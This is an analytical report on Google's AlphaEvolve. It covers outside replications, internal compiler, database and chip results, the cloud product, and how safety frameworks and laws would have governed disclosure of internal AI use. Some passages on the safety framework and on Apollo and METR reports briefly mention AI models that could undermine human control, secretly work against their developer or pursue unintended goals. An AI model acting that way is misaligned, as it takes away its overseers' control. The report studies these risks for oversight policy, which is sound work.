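By 2 June 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement, Asankhaya Sharma had released OpenEvolve, a free, open version of AlphaEvolve based on the white paper's description.

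Others followed, including CodeEvolve, a system from a Brazilian team. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of them and set new records on two, one about packing 32 circles into a square and one about placing points. It did clearly worse on autocorrelation inequalities, a type of problem in analysis. With a small model that anyone can download, it still beat AlphaEvolve's published results on both circle-packing problems, at about a tenth of the cost of using leading commercial models.

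CodeEvolve's results are good evidence that AlphaEvolve's method works outside Google, but not that CodeEvolve is the better system. In their main tests, Assumpção and colleagues used Gemini 2.5, which is newer than the Gemini 2.0 models in Google's white paper. They also knew which scores were possible, which Google's team did not know when it ran AlphaEvolve.

Outsiders have had success with computer systems too. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) describes using OpenEvolve to write a program that orders a batch of database transactions so that the batch finishes sooner. The order matters because transactions that write to the same data can delay each other. The program starts with the transactions that write least, tries each one in every position, and then swaps pairs to look for further gains. It cut the total time by 34% compared with an established method. Nobody had published that solution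 before, so the model can't simply have reproduced it from its training data.

None of this confirms the 0.7% figure. An outsider can run Google's seven-line scheduling rule on other companies' records, but the result would depend on those companies' jobs, machines and old rules. Repeating Google's measurement would require Google's workloads and the rule AlphaEvolve replaced, and Google has published neither.

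Google could give stronger evidence without releasing its data. Karimi and colleagues, who study heuristics written by language models, run the old and new rules on the same workloads and record the differences. They then use workloads that were not used in the search to calculate how bad the average difference in the worst 5% of cases could plausibly be. If even that figure shows an improvement, they certify the new rule with 99% confidence. They certified 24 of the 35 rules they tested. A similar calculation for Borg would show whether AlphaEvolve's rule had made some of Google's workloads slower or more wasteful, and Google would only have to publish a few numbers.

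### Magellan and the compiler

The best-documented internal result since the announcement is Magellan, which uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rules inside a compiler. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) presented it to compiler developers on 28 October 2025, and a paper followed in January 2026.

Magellan's main task was inlining, in which the compiler can replace a call to a function with a copy of that function's code. Suppose a function has 50 instructions and each call to it takes 5. Inlining replaces 55 instructions with 50 if the program calls the function once, but 100 with 500 if the program calls it ten times. Real cases are harder to judge because the copied code sometimes lets the compiler delete other code nearby.

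*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) started from a rule that never inlined anything. The evaluator compiled one of Google's internal search programs with each candidate rule and measured the size of the result. After a day and a half, the best rule made the program 5.23% smaller than the standard hand-written rule did, and had 143 lines of code instead of 2,115. As with the scheduling rule, a bad candidate could make the program larger but couldn't break it, because the compiler first checked whether each inlining was allowed.

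AlphaEvolve's search went faster when the language model wrote a rule with blanks for the numbers and a conventional optimizer filled them in. This method reached a 5% reduction in about five hours and cut the share of failed candidates from over 65% to 13%.

The evolved rule reduced size by an average of 8.79% across more than ten of Google's production programs. In Google DeepMind's one-year update of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's insights led to compiler strategies that cut the storage software takes up by "nearly 9%". That figure almost certainly comes from this result. They also thank three of Magellan's developers in the post.

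The 8.79% reduction is relative to the hand-written rule, but Google already had a neural network that made inlining decisions in products such as Chrome for phones. That network reduced the size of the same programs by 8.52%, so switching from it to the evolved rule would shrink a program by only about another 0.3% (0.9121/0.9148 ≈ 0.997). The larger benefit is that engineers can read and maintain the evolved rule like any other code, and don't have to build a neural network into the compiler.

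Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at a rule that made the test program 2.4% slower than the standard rule did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro couldn't beat the standard rule in about a week when it started from scratch. When Chen and colleagues started it from the older model's best rule instead, it beat the standard rule by 0.61%.

Magellan probably wasn't in use when Google first described it. One of the October slides lists inlining for size as "currently in production", but the products it names used the neural network, and the January paper still calls that network "currently-used". The experiments used compiler code from summer 2025, so Google disclosed the result within a few months of finding it.

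### Caches, Spanner and TPU design

The May 2026 update also mentions better rules for what a cache should delete, found in two days instead of months. This probably refers to *ArchAgent* (2026), which had AlphaEvolve write rules for a processor's cache and tested them in ChampSim, a public simulator. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) applies the approach to predicting what data a processor will need next. It reports that the first system's rules let simulated processors complete 0.9% more instructions per cycle than the best previous rule on a standard set of single-core tests, and over 5.3% more on public records of Google's workloads.

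These gains were measured in a simulator. A processor's cache rule is part of its circuitry, so the new rule would not save any computing until Google built a chip that used it. Outsiders can check this result more easily than the scheduling rule because the simulator and the records of Google's workloads are both public.

Spanner, one of Google's databases, collects new data in memory, writes it to storage in sorted files and later merges the files, a step called compaction. Every merge writes the same data again. If 1 GB of new data eventually causes 10 GB of writing, the write amplification is 10. According to the update, AlphaEvolve improved the rules for compaction and reduced write amplification by 20%, which would bring it down to 8 in this example.

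Merging less often is an easy way to get such a reduction, but the database then has more files to search for each read, and old versions take up space for longer. Novikov and colleagues give no figures for read speed or storage space, so it's hard to tell how much of the 20% was a net gain.

Novikov and colleagues don't say when TPU designers began using AlphaEvolve regularly. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, writes in the update that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. This may be a new circuit, because the one in the 2025 white paper only removed unnecessary bits, which other design software had also caught, and few engineers would call that counterintuitive. If Dean meant the older circuit, he makes it sound more important than the white paper did.

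The update gives the least detail about the uses closest to AI research. One sentence lists "neural network building blocks", synthetic data generation and safety measures for frontier models among the areas where AlphaEvolve had driven innovation, with no figures for any of them. A better network design or better training data could matter much more to the next Gemini than a smaller program or more efficient database writes.

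The disclosure lag is impossible to measure for any of these results:

| Result | First public report | First use inside Google | What can be said about the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler rules (Magellan) | October 2025 | Not stated | Google reported the experiments within months, probably before any use |
| Processor cache rules | February 2026 | No use reported | None to measure yet |
| Spanner compaction | May 2026 | Not stated | Under a year if the work began after the 2025 announcement |
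| Regular use in TPU design | May 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
| "Counterintuitive" TPU circuit | May 2026, or May 2025 if it is the older circuit | Not stated | Unknown |

The 2025 announcement said the scheduling rule had been in use for "over a year", but the 2026 update gives no similar durations. Outsiders therefore know about more of AlphaEvolve's internal uses than they did in 2025, but less about when each one started.

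### AlphaEvolve as a product

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers on 9 December 2025. In that announcement, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated internal results from May and added no new ones. On 9 July 2026, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that all Google Cloud customers could use it. This wider access came about 14 months after the May 2025 announcement and more than two years after Google put AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule into production.

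Customers run the evaluator on their own computers and send Google only the starting program and the scores. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report gains much larger than most of Google's own. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%, and JetBrains made its programming software 15–20% faster.

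One reason for the difference is that Google's engineers had spent years improving Borg and the Gemini kernels, which left less for AlphaEvolve to improve. Another is that Google selected these success stories for its marketing. Its figure for the advertising company WPP also changed, from 10% accuracy gains in the May update to a range of 5–10% in the July post. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer, called the work an encouraging first step and gave no figure for the speed gained.

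InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* noted that the release came with no independent benchmarks or prices. It also described a split among programmers after Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, tried the approach on it. Some thought it would never work for them, others felt they had watched months of their work done in an hour, and one commenter thought both groups were right.

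The customer list has also weakened one of Davis's criticisms. In June 2025 he saw no evidence, and little reason to expect, that AlphaEvolve would be useful in any science except mathematics. By May 2026 Google had used it to improve a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Aaron Wenger, a senior director at PacBio, which makes DNA sequencers, confirmed that the change made the machines meaningfully more accurate. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve had produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, and that it had run the new circuits on its Willow processor.

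### Newer systems in late 2026

By November 2026, AlphaEvolve was no longer Google's only system for this kind of work. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) describes MaxKernel, a group of agents that use compiler feedback to write and improve TPU kernels. On eight production kernels, MaxKernel's versions ran on average 2.32 times as fast as human-written ones. On a public set of 50 tasks, the average speedup was 1.58 times.

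Making a kernel 2.32 times as fast shortens training by nearly 3% if the kernel takes up 5% of training time, as AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel probably did. Google reported a 1% reduction from AlphaEvolve's rule. But the two systems worked on different kernels, and the human versions may have been easier to beat in one case than in the other. Google has put MaxKernel in a public code repository, so outsiders can try it on their own kernels.

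Some of the newest work also checks its results more thoroughly. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 23 November 2026) describes teams of agents that improve quantum algorithms for modeling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Sergey Shirobokov is one of AlphaEvolve's developers. In formal verification, software checks a mathematical proof step by step, which can rule out the rare errors that tests on random inputs miss.

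## Rules and reports on internal AI use since 2025

In 2024 Google alone decided when to tell the public about AlphaEvolve. Neither the law nor its own safety policy required it to report what its AI did inside its data centers. Google has since revised that policy three times, and California, the European Union and New York have written rules for developers of the most capable models. Even if all of these rules had been in force in spring 2024, they would almost certainly not have made Google reveal the scheduling rule any sooner. The EU's rules might have alerted a regulator, but not the public, to the kernel gain a few months early.

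The rules apply to AI models, and Borg runs the scheduling rule without one, so a regulator could have asked about the search that produced the scheduling rule but not about the year or more in which it ran. The rules are also meant to prevent disasters, and neither the scheduling rule nor the faster kernel was dangerous.

### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out which dangerous model capabilities the company tests for and what it does when they appear. It relies on "critical capability levels", which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, when Borg was already using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. In a post on the same day, Google DeepMind (2024) described these risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". The rule doesn't contradict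 that, since a 0.7% saving is nowhere near a severe risk.

Every version has one threshold for models that speed up AI research and a higher one for models that automate it. The table shows how the lower threshold has changed and what each version requires for internal deployment.

| Version | Date | Threshold for speeding up AI research | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Monitoring of large-scale internal use appears among the stronger safeguards, but no threshold requires it yet |
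| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | No review for this threshold before internal use |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with "historical rates" | Review before large-scale internal deployment |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Same as 3.0 | Review before high-risk internal deployment |

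AlphaEvolve's gains were far below all of these thresholds. Suppose better algorithms normally cut the computing needed to train a given model to a third every year. At triple the pace, they would cut it to a twenty-seventh, a further factor of nine. The faster Gemini kernel cut training time by 1%. Google would have needed about 219 separate savings of that size in one year to reach the factor of nine (0.99²¹⁹ ≈ 1/9). Doubling the pace, the example in version 2.0, would have taken about 109.

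The wording has also shifted from what a model could do to what it has done. Under version 1.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could speed up research when a laboratory used it widely. Under version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), both possible and actual acceleration counted. Since version 3.0, a model crosses the threshold only if somebody has used it to speed up AI progress.

The newer threshold is harder for outsiders to check. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its post on version 3.0 that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but this definition no longer gives a number or baseline years. An outsider would now have to ask Google which years count as historical and how much acceleration counts as substantial. If the baseline moves forward over time, earlier gains from AI become part of the normal rate.

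AlphaEvolve was also far from the automation threshold. In version 1.0, a model reached the threshold if it could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, instead required that a model be able to take over all the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost. "Any team" presumably means whichever team one picks. If it meant at least one team, the threshold would be much lower, because a small team might only tune kernels. Even under that reading, AlphaEvolve would not have qualified in 2025, since people had to choose the problem and write the evaluator.

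### Internal deployment under the framework

In version 1.0 of the framework, the second of three safeguard levels above the status quo included automatic monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. But Google DeepMind had not yet decided which capabilities required which level. It aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025, by which time the scheduling rule had been running for at least seven months.

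Version 2.0 required a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced a model's risk to an acceptable level. For models that could speed up AI research, Google had to review this argument only before general release. Google also planned to monitor a model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses if the model might be able to undermine human control. A less capable model used only by Google's employees needed neither the review nor the monitoring.

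Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* extended the review to large-scale internal deployments of models that had reached one of the AI research thresholds. Version 3.1 (2026) replaced "large-scale" with "high-risk", which it defines as uses by Google employees that could enable severe threats. Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research.

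That change matters for a system like AlphaEvolve because a few engineers using it to search for a better kernel may not count as a large-scale deployment, but their work is arguably a small part of automating AI research. Version 3.1 could therefore require a review of such work, but only if the underlying model had already reached a threshold. No available evidence suggests that the models behind AlphaEvolve had reached one by May 2025.

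Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that Google can't rule out its undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal deployments. This could bring more internal uses under review, but Google would be looking for signs of misbehavior, not efficiency gains.

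Another limitation is that the framework requires the main capability assessment only before a new model's first release outside Google. If Google kept a model for internal use only, the framework would set no date for this assessment, although Google says that it can monitor a model throughout its life. This probably made little difference for AlphaEvolve, because the Gemini 2.0 models named in the white paper were available to outsiders within months.

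One provision, in the framework since version 3.0, does apply directly to gains like AlphaEvolve's. For most dangers, testers must allow for attackers who work harder than they did to bring out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use how much AI is speeding up its own research to judge how close a model is to the thresholds. A record of kernel gains and engineering time saved would be useful evidence, but the framework doesn't require Google to publish it.

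### Who learns when a model reaches a threshold

In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind was only exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a threshold. Since version 2.0, it has said that it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if Google itself judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards have not dealt with. If Google had doubled the pace of its AI research but judged its safeguards adequate, it would not have had to tell anyone.

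The framework's main response to faster AI research is to protect the model from theft. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 2.0, it noted that it recommended "particularly high" security for these thresholds. The current version recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, on a scale from the research organization RAND in which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. This makes sense if the main fear is theft. It does less about another danger described in Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, that AI progress could become too fast for human oversight and governance, because governments can hardly adapt to an acceleration they don't know about.

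An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower thresholds and stronger security but calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on Google's internal judgment. The criticism seems fair, since the governance section is a single paragraph and doesn't name the bodies that approve a deployment, whereas version 2.0 named three councils. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

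### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report regularly to the state on risks from internal use if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Google easily meets the revenue test.

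These companies must publish a safety framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If SB 53 had applied from spring 2024, Google would have sent about four summaries before it announced AlphaEvolve.

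Those summaries would not have needed to mention AlphaEvolve, because a kernel that shortens training by 1% does not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

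Even if a bad scheduling rule had crashed Google's cloud services and cost its customers more than $1 billion, the failure might not have counted under the law. Lost business may not be property damage, and a mistake in code that engineers had reviewed and installed is different from a model escaping control.

SB 53 might not have covered the model that found the scheduling rule anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has estimated that Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model in early 2024, with about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the law's threshold. The early AlphaEvolve may have used a smaller model.

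The public would have learned nothing from the summaries either way, because companies submit them confidentially and the law exempts the summaries from California's public records act. Companies have to publish only the framework and a report with each newly released model.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to fulfill them. Google has signed the code, which is voluntary. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

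The code's chapter on safety covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was above this line, while PaLM 2, the family that included FunSearch's coding model, was slightly below it at about 7 × 10²⁴. Google hasn't said which model the early AlphaEvolve used, so it's unclear whether the EU's rules would have covered the search for the scheduling rule.

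Using a model only internally doesn't necessarily exempt its developer from the act's duties. The act's preamble says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

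Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in the development of other models. Of the provisions considered here, this one is the most relevant to AlphaEvolve, because Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models.

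The AI Office would still have learned little. Under the code, a company has to describe the use but not the size of the gain, so Google could have written that Gemini helped to optimize its training software without mentioning the 23% or the 1%. The first Gemini 2.0 model came out in December 2024, so the Office would have heard about the kernel at most about five months before the announcement. If AlphaEvolve hadn't yet found the block-size rule by then, the use might have appeared only in an update. Updates on a company's most capable models are due at least every six months, with some exceptions, so this one might not have been due until June 2025, after the announcement.

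The scheduling rule fits the provision less well. Borg runs all kinds of jobs, and assigning them to machines more efficiently isn't model development. Google might have mentioned it as another use of the model, but the code doesn't clearly require that much detail.

The public might have heard nothing. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and a 1% saving in training time hardly meets that test.

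METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample policy that companies can adapt to rules of this kind. The August edition (METR, 2025) covers models that a company develops, sells "or use[s]" and links to the code's safety chapter. The November edition (METR, 2025) has a separate section on reports about the risks of internal use. A company that followed this sample closely would examine its internal models more carefully than Google did in 2024, but it would still be looking for large-scale harm.

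### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet required Google to report anything.

Like SB 53, it applies to large developers of frontier models. They will have to publish their safety plans and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports.

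New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's, which is 15 days for most incidents. But both deadlines apply only when there is an incident to report. AlphaEvolve's searches produced improvements that Google's engineers tested before installing, so New York would have had no more reason than California to ask about them.

### What Google has published voluntarily

At a White House meeting in July 2023, before Google installed the scheduling rule, it and several other companies promised to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the current best. According to Fortune (2025), these reports were supposed to include safety evaluations and significant limitations in performance. The promise covered only public releases, so it didn't apply to the internal use of AlphaEvolve.

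Google was also slow to keep the promise. In April 2025, five weeks before the AlphaEvolve announcement, Fortune reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report. A similar promise about internal systems would probably have been even harder to enforce than one about a public model, because outsiders wouldn't have known that a report was due.

By late 2026 Google was publishing more on the subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about five pages to the risks of AI that does AI research. Its main findings are that AI is not significantly accelerating Google's AI research and development from end to end, but is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

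The two findings are compatible. Removing a stage that took 10% of a project's time makes the project only 1.11 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to remove half the work without creating new delays elsewhere.

Google's report matters for the AlphaEvolve case because it addresses the company's AI research as a whole, which the earlier figures for the share of new code written by AI and a list of successful results couldn't do. But Google reached the conclusion itself, and an overall assessment doesn't have to reveal any particular gain or when its use began. It's also unclear how much acceleration Google would call significant, because its framework no longer gives a number for comparison.

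Google DeepMind includes separate sections on independent external testing in its assessments of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but not in its assessment of AI research. An outside evaluator with access to Google's internal data in 2024 could have learned about the scheduling rule within months. The public might still not have heard about it if Google had insisted on keeping the details private.

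### How each instrument would have applied to AlphaEvolve

The table applies each instrument as if it had been in force throughout the year of internal use.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who is told | Result for AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Public release of a model more powerful than the current best | The public | No report of either gain |
| Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 (May 2024) | None set for disclosure | Nobody yet | No report of either gain |
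| Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 to 3.1 (February 2025 to April 2026) | A model at a critical level that poses a material risk without adequate safeguards | Governments, if Google decides that the conditions hold | No report of either gain |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | No need to mention either gain |
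| EU code of practice (duties since August 2025) | Release of a model with systemic risk, and later updates | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries only where necessary | Scheduling rule: probably no report. Kernel: perhaps a mention up to five months early, without figures |
| RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | A safety incident | New York State, within 72 hours | No report of either gain |
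| A safety report like the one on Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Release of a new model | The public | An overall judgment, probably without either gain |

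## What the delay does and does not show

Google used AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for at least a year before telling the public, and none of the laws and policies written since would have required it to report the rule sooner. How much the delay mattered depends partly on the size of the gains. On current estimates, the scheduling rule and the faster Gemini kernel were each worth a few days of ordinary progress. Researchers who worry about secret AI use inside companies are concerned about far larger gains, and AlphaEvolve is only weak evidence of how a company would handle gains that large.

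### How many days the gains were worth

Developers need less computing each year to train a model of a given ability, because they find better algorithms and better data. Suppose the amount they need falls to 1/*g* of its previous level every year. A saving of *x* is then worth

ln(1/(1 − *x*)) / ln(*g*)

years of progress. The kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so *x* is 0.01. If *g* is 3, the formula gives 0.0091 years, or 3.3 days. A laboratory without the faster kernel would need about that long to make up the difference through ordinary progress.

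Nobody knows *g* precisely. In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' capabilities with the computing used to train them, and its central estimate is about 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds 1.6 when the training data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study.

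| Source | Yearly improvement (*g*) | Value of a 1% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 7.8 days |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 3.3 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.0 days |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.6 days |

The faster the field moves, the fewer days a given saving is worth. At the ends of Ho's range, 2 and 50, the kernel is worth 5.3 days and 0.9 days respectively. The error ranges in some of the studies he reviews go as low as 1.1, which would make the kernel worth more than five weeks, but he considers progress that slow unlikely.

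The conversion is imprecise because estimates of training efficiency usually count the arithmetic operations that training requires. A better block size lets the chips finish the same operations sooner, so even a large speedup wouldn't change that count. The practical effect is similar, since either way Google can train a better model on the same chips in the same time. Gundlach finds that improvements that don't reduce the number of operations have been relatively minor so far.

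The scheduling rule's 0.7% gain is better compared with the growth of computing capacity. If capacity doubles every year, the gain equals about four days of growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the gain equals 2.7 days. Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, told employees in November 2025 that the company had to double its capacity for serving AI every six months, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in Fortune. At that rate, the gain would equal 1.8 days of growth.

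Those growth rates are for AI chips, but the rule mostly helps fill ordinary processors and memory. That part of Google's fleet probably grows much more slowly, so the ten-day estimate, which assumes 30% growth a year, may be more accurate.

Neither percentage applies to all the computing that Google's AI researchers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. It doesn't break down DeepMind's computing by use, but it does for OpenAI, where about half of all computing in 2025 went to research and training. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs. If DeepMind's pattern was similar, its final runs used fewer than 400,000 H100 equivalents, and saving 1% of that would free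 fewer than 4,000, or less than 0.25% of DeepMind's total.

All this fits the white paper, where Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loops take months. They also mention a next step that could matter more: Google could train a new Gemini model on the results of AlphaEvolve's long searches, so that it could do similar work with less searching. They expect this to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too, but don't report trying it.

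### An ordinary delay

The simplest explanation for the year of silence is that companies test things before publishing them and a seven-line formula didn't seem like news. This is the author's own interpretation, and nobody appears to have published it as an account of AlphaEvolve. Engineers had checked the formula, which was readable code, so no AI system was making decisions in the data centers that the public might have wanted to know about.

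Delays of this length are also common. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) collected the few examples they could find at other companies. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Stix and colleagues call OpenAI's caution here commendable because the company used the time to study the risks. Google usually took between a few months and a year and a half to disclose its earlier AI work on its own systems.

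Testing can't account for most of the AlphaEvolve delay, however. Google tested the rule before installing it, and the "over a year" of use began only after that. Measuring the effect on the live fleet would have taken more time, but hardly twelve months. The remaining explanations are the time it takes to write up a result and perhaps a wish to wait for more impressive ones.

That is still the most likely explanation. Google took about as long to describe ECO, its system for fixing wasteful code, and had no obvious reason to hide either system. When it announced AlphaEvolve, it published the scheduling rule in full. If Google had wanted to keep the rule secret, it would have withheld the code and published only the percentage.

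An ordinary delay can still leave the public poorly informed. If a year's delay is normal before announcing a 0.7% gain, it might also be normal for a much bigger gain.

### An out-of-date picture of AI progress

Stix and colleagues published their report in April 2025, one month before the AlphaEvolve announcement. They argue, roughly, that the most advanced AI systems exist inside the companies that build them before anyone else can use them, and that one of the most valuable uses of such a system is to take over the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. A company that manages this could keep extending its lead, they argue, so it has a reason to keep its best system away from competitors and even to stop talking about it. Outsiders would then judge the state of AI by whatever the company had last chosen to release.

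A group of specialists searched for public evidence of how companies were using AI internally, found very little, and acknowledged the gap. Their example from Google was Pichai's figure for the share of new code written by AI. By then Borg had been using AlphaEvolve's rule for at least ten months. This was the most relevant example at Google, but they had no way of finding it.

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a related argument, criticizing companies for testing models only just before release. Employees could secretly misuse a model, thieves could steal it, or it could pursue unintended goals, all before the public knew it existed. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also argued that people have a right to know about powerful models so that they can prepare. For example,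 it said that people who know a program can make photorealistic images can be suspicious of photographs.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the law mostly applies to a system once it is released outside the company. This works poorly if a system can use other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start new training runs, because no single inspection would reveal the combined risk.

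Some AI researchers expect more of this secrecy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews about what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant called internal-only use a big risk factor "because there's just less information". Others pointed to pressures against secrecy, such as the need to earn money from a model, employee leaks, and the industry's love of boasting.

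AlphaEvolve is an awkward example for this side of the debate. Stix and colleagues limit their report to highly advanced systems with broad abilities, and consider small, specialized systems unlikely to cause severe harm in most cases. AlphaEvolve falls between the two. It used general-purpose language models and worked on the equipment used to train later models, but it could edit only the code that people had marked, and engineers decided what to install. Stix and colleagues worry most about an AI system secretly working against its developer and a company gathering enormous power unnoticed. A slightly better way of assigning jobs to machines makes neither much more likely.

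In early May 2025, an outsider's picture of AlphaEvolve's contribution to Google was at least a year out of date, but correcting it would have changed an estimate of Google's position by only days. The news would have been more useful as evidence that a search run by a language model could beat, on real machines, a rule that Google's engineers had spent years refining. FunSearch's packing results had already suggested this was possible in December 2023, so a well-informed reader shouldn't have been very surprised.

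The concern is therefore reasonable, and AlphaEvolve is a real but minor instance of it. The case does not prove that companies are hiding rapid self-improvement.

### Would better measurements have caught it?

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measurements to help show how much of AI research AI is doing, and with what effects. They point out that most existing evidence comes from benchmarks, which may reveal little about real work. Each measurement has weaknesses, so they recommend using several together.

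Most of the 14 measures would not have revealed AlphaEvolve. One is the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, counted in arithmetic operations. The kernel gain would not have appeared in that count, and a 1% change would be too small to notice anyway in a quantity that changes several-fold a year. Another is how a company divides its computing among different activities, which could reveal a shift toward running AI models internally. But an AlphaEvolve search needs only thousands of model calls, a tiny amount for a company that serves Gemini to the public. A third is a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. AlphaEvolve would not have added much to that list, since people approved the code before it went into use.

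Tracking how researchers spend their time would have offered the best chance of noticing something. Time-tracking software would have recorded that tuning the Gemini kernel went from taking weeks or months to taking days, and a staff survey about AI's usefulness might have detected the change too.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly with companies' figures combined into industry totals. They name four promising candidates: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research, the allocation of computing, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. The list doesn't include time use or staff surveys, so a government that followed this advice would probably still not have heard about AlphaEvolve. That may be acceptable, because the four candidates suit the more serious dangers and no reporting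 system can catch every 1% gain without overwhelming its readers.

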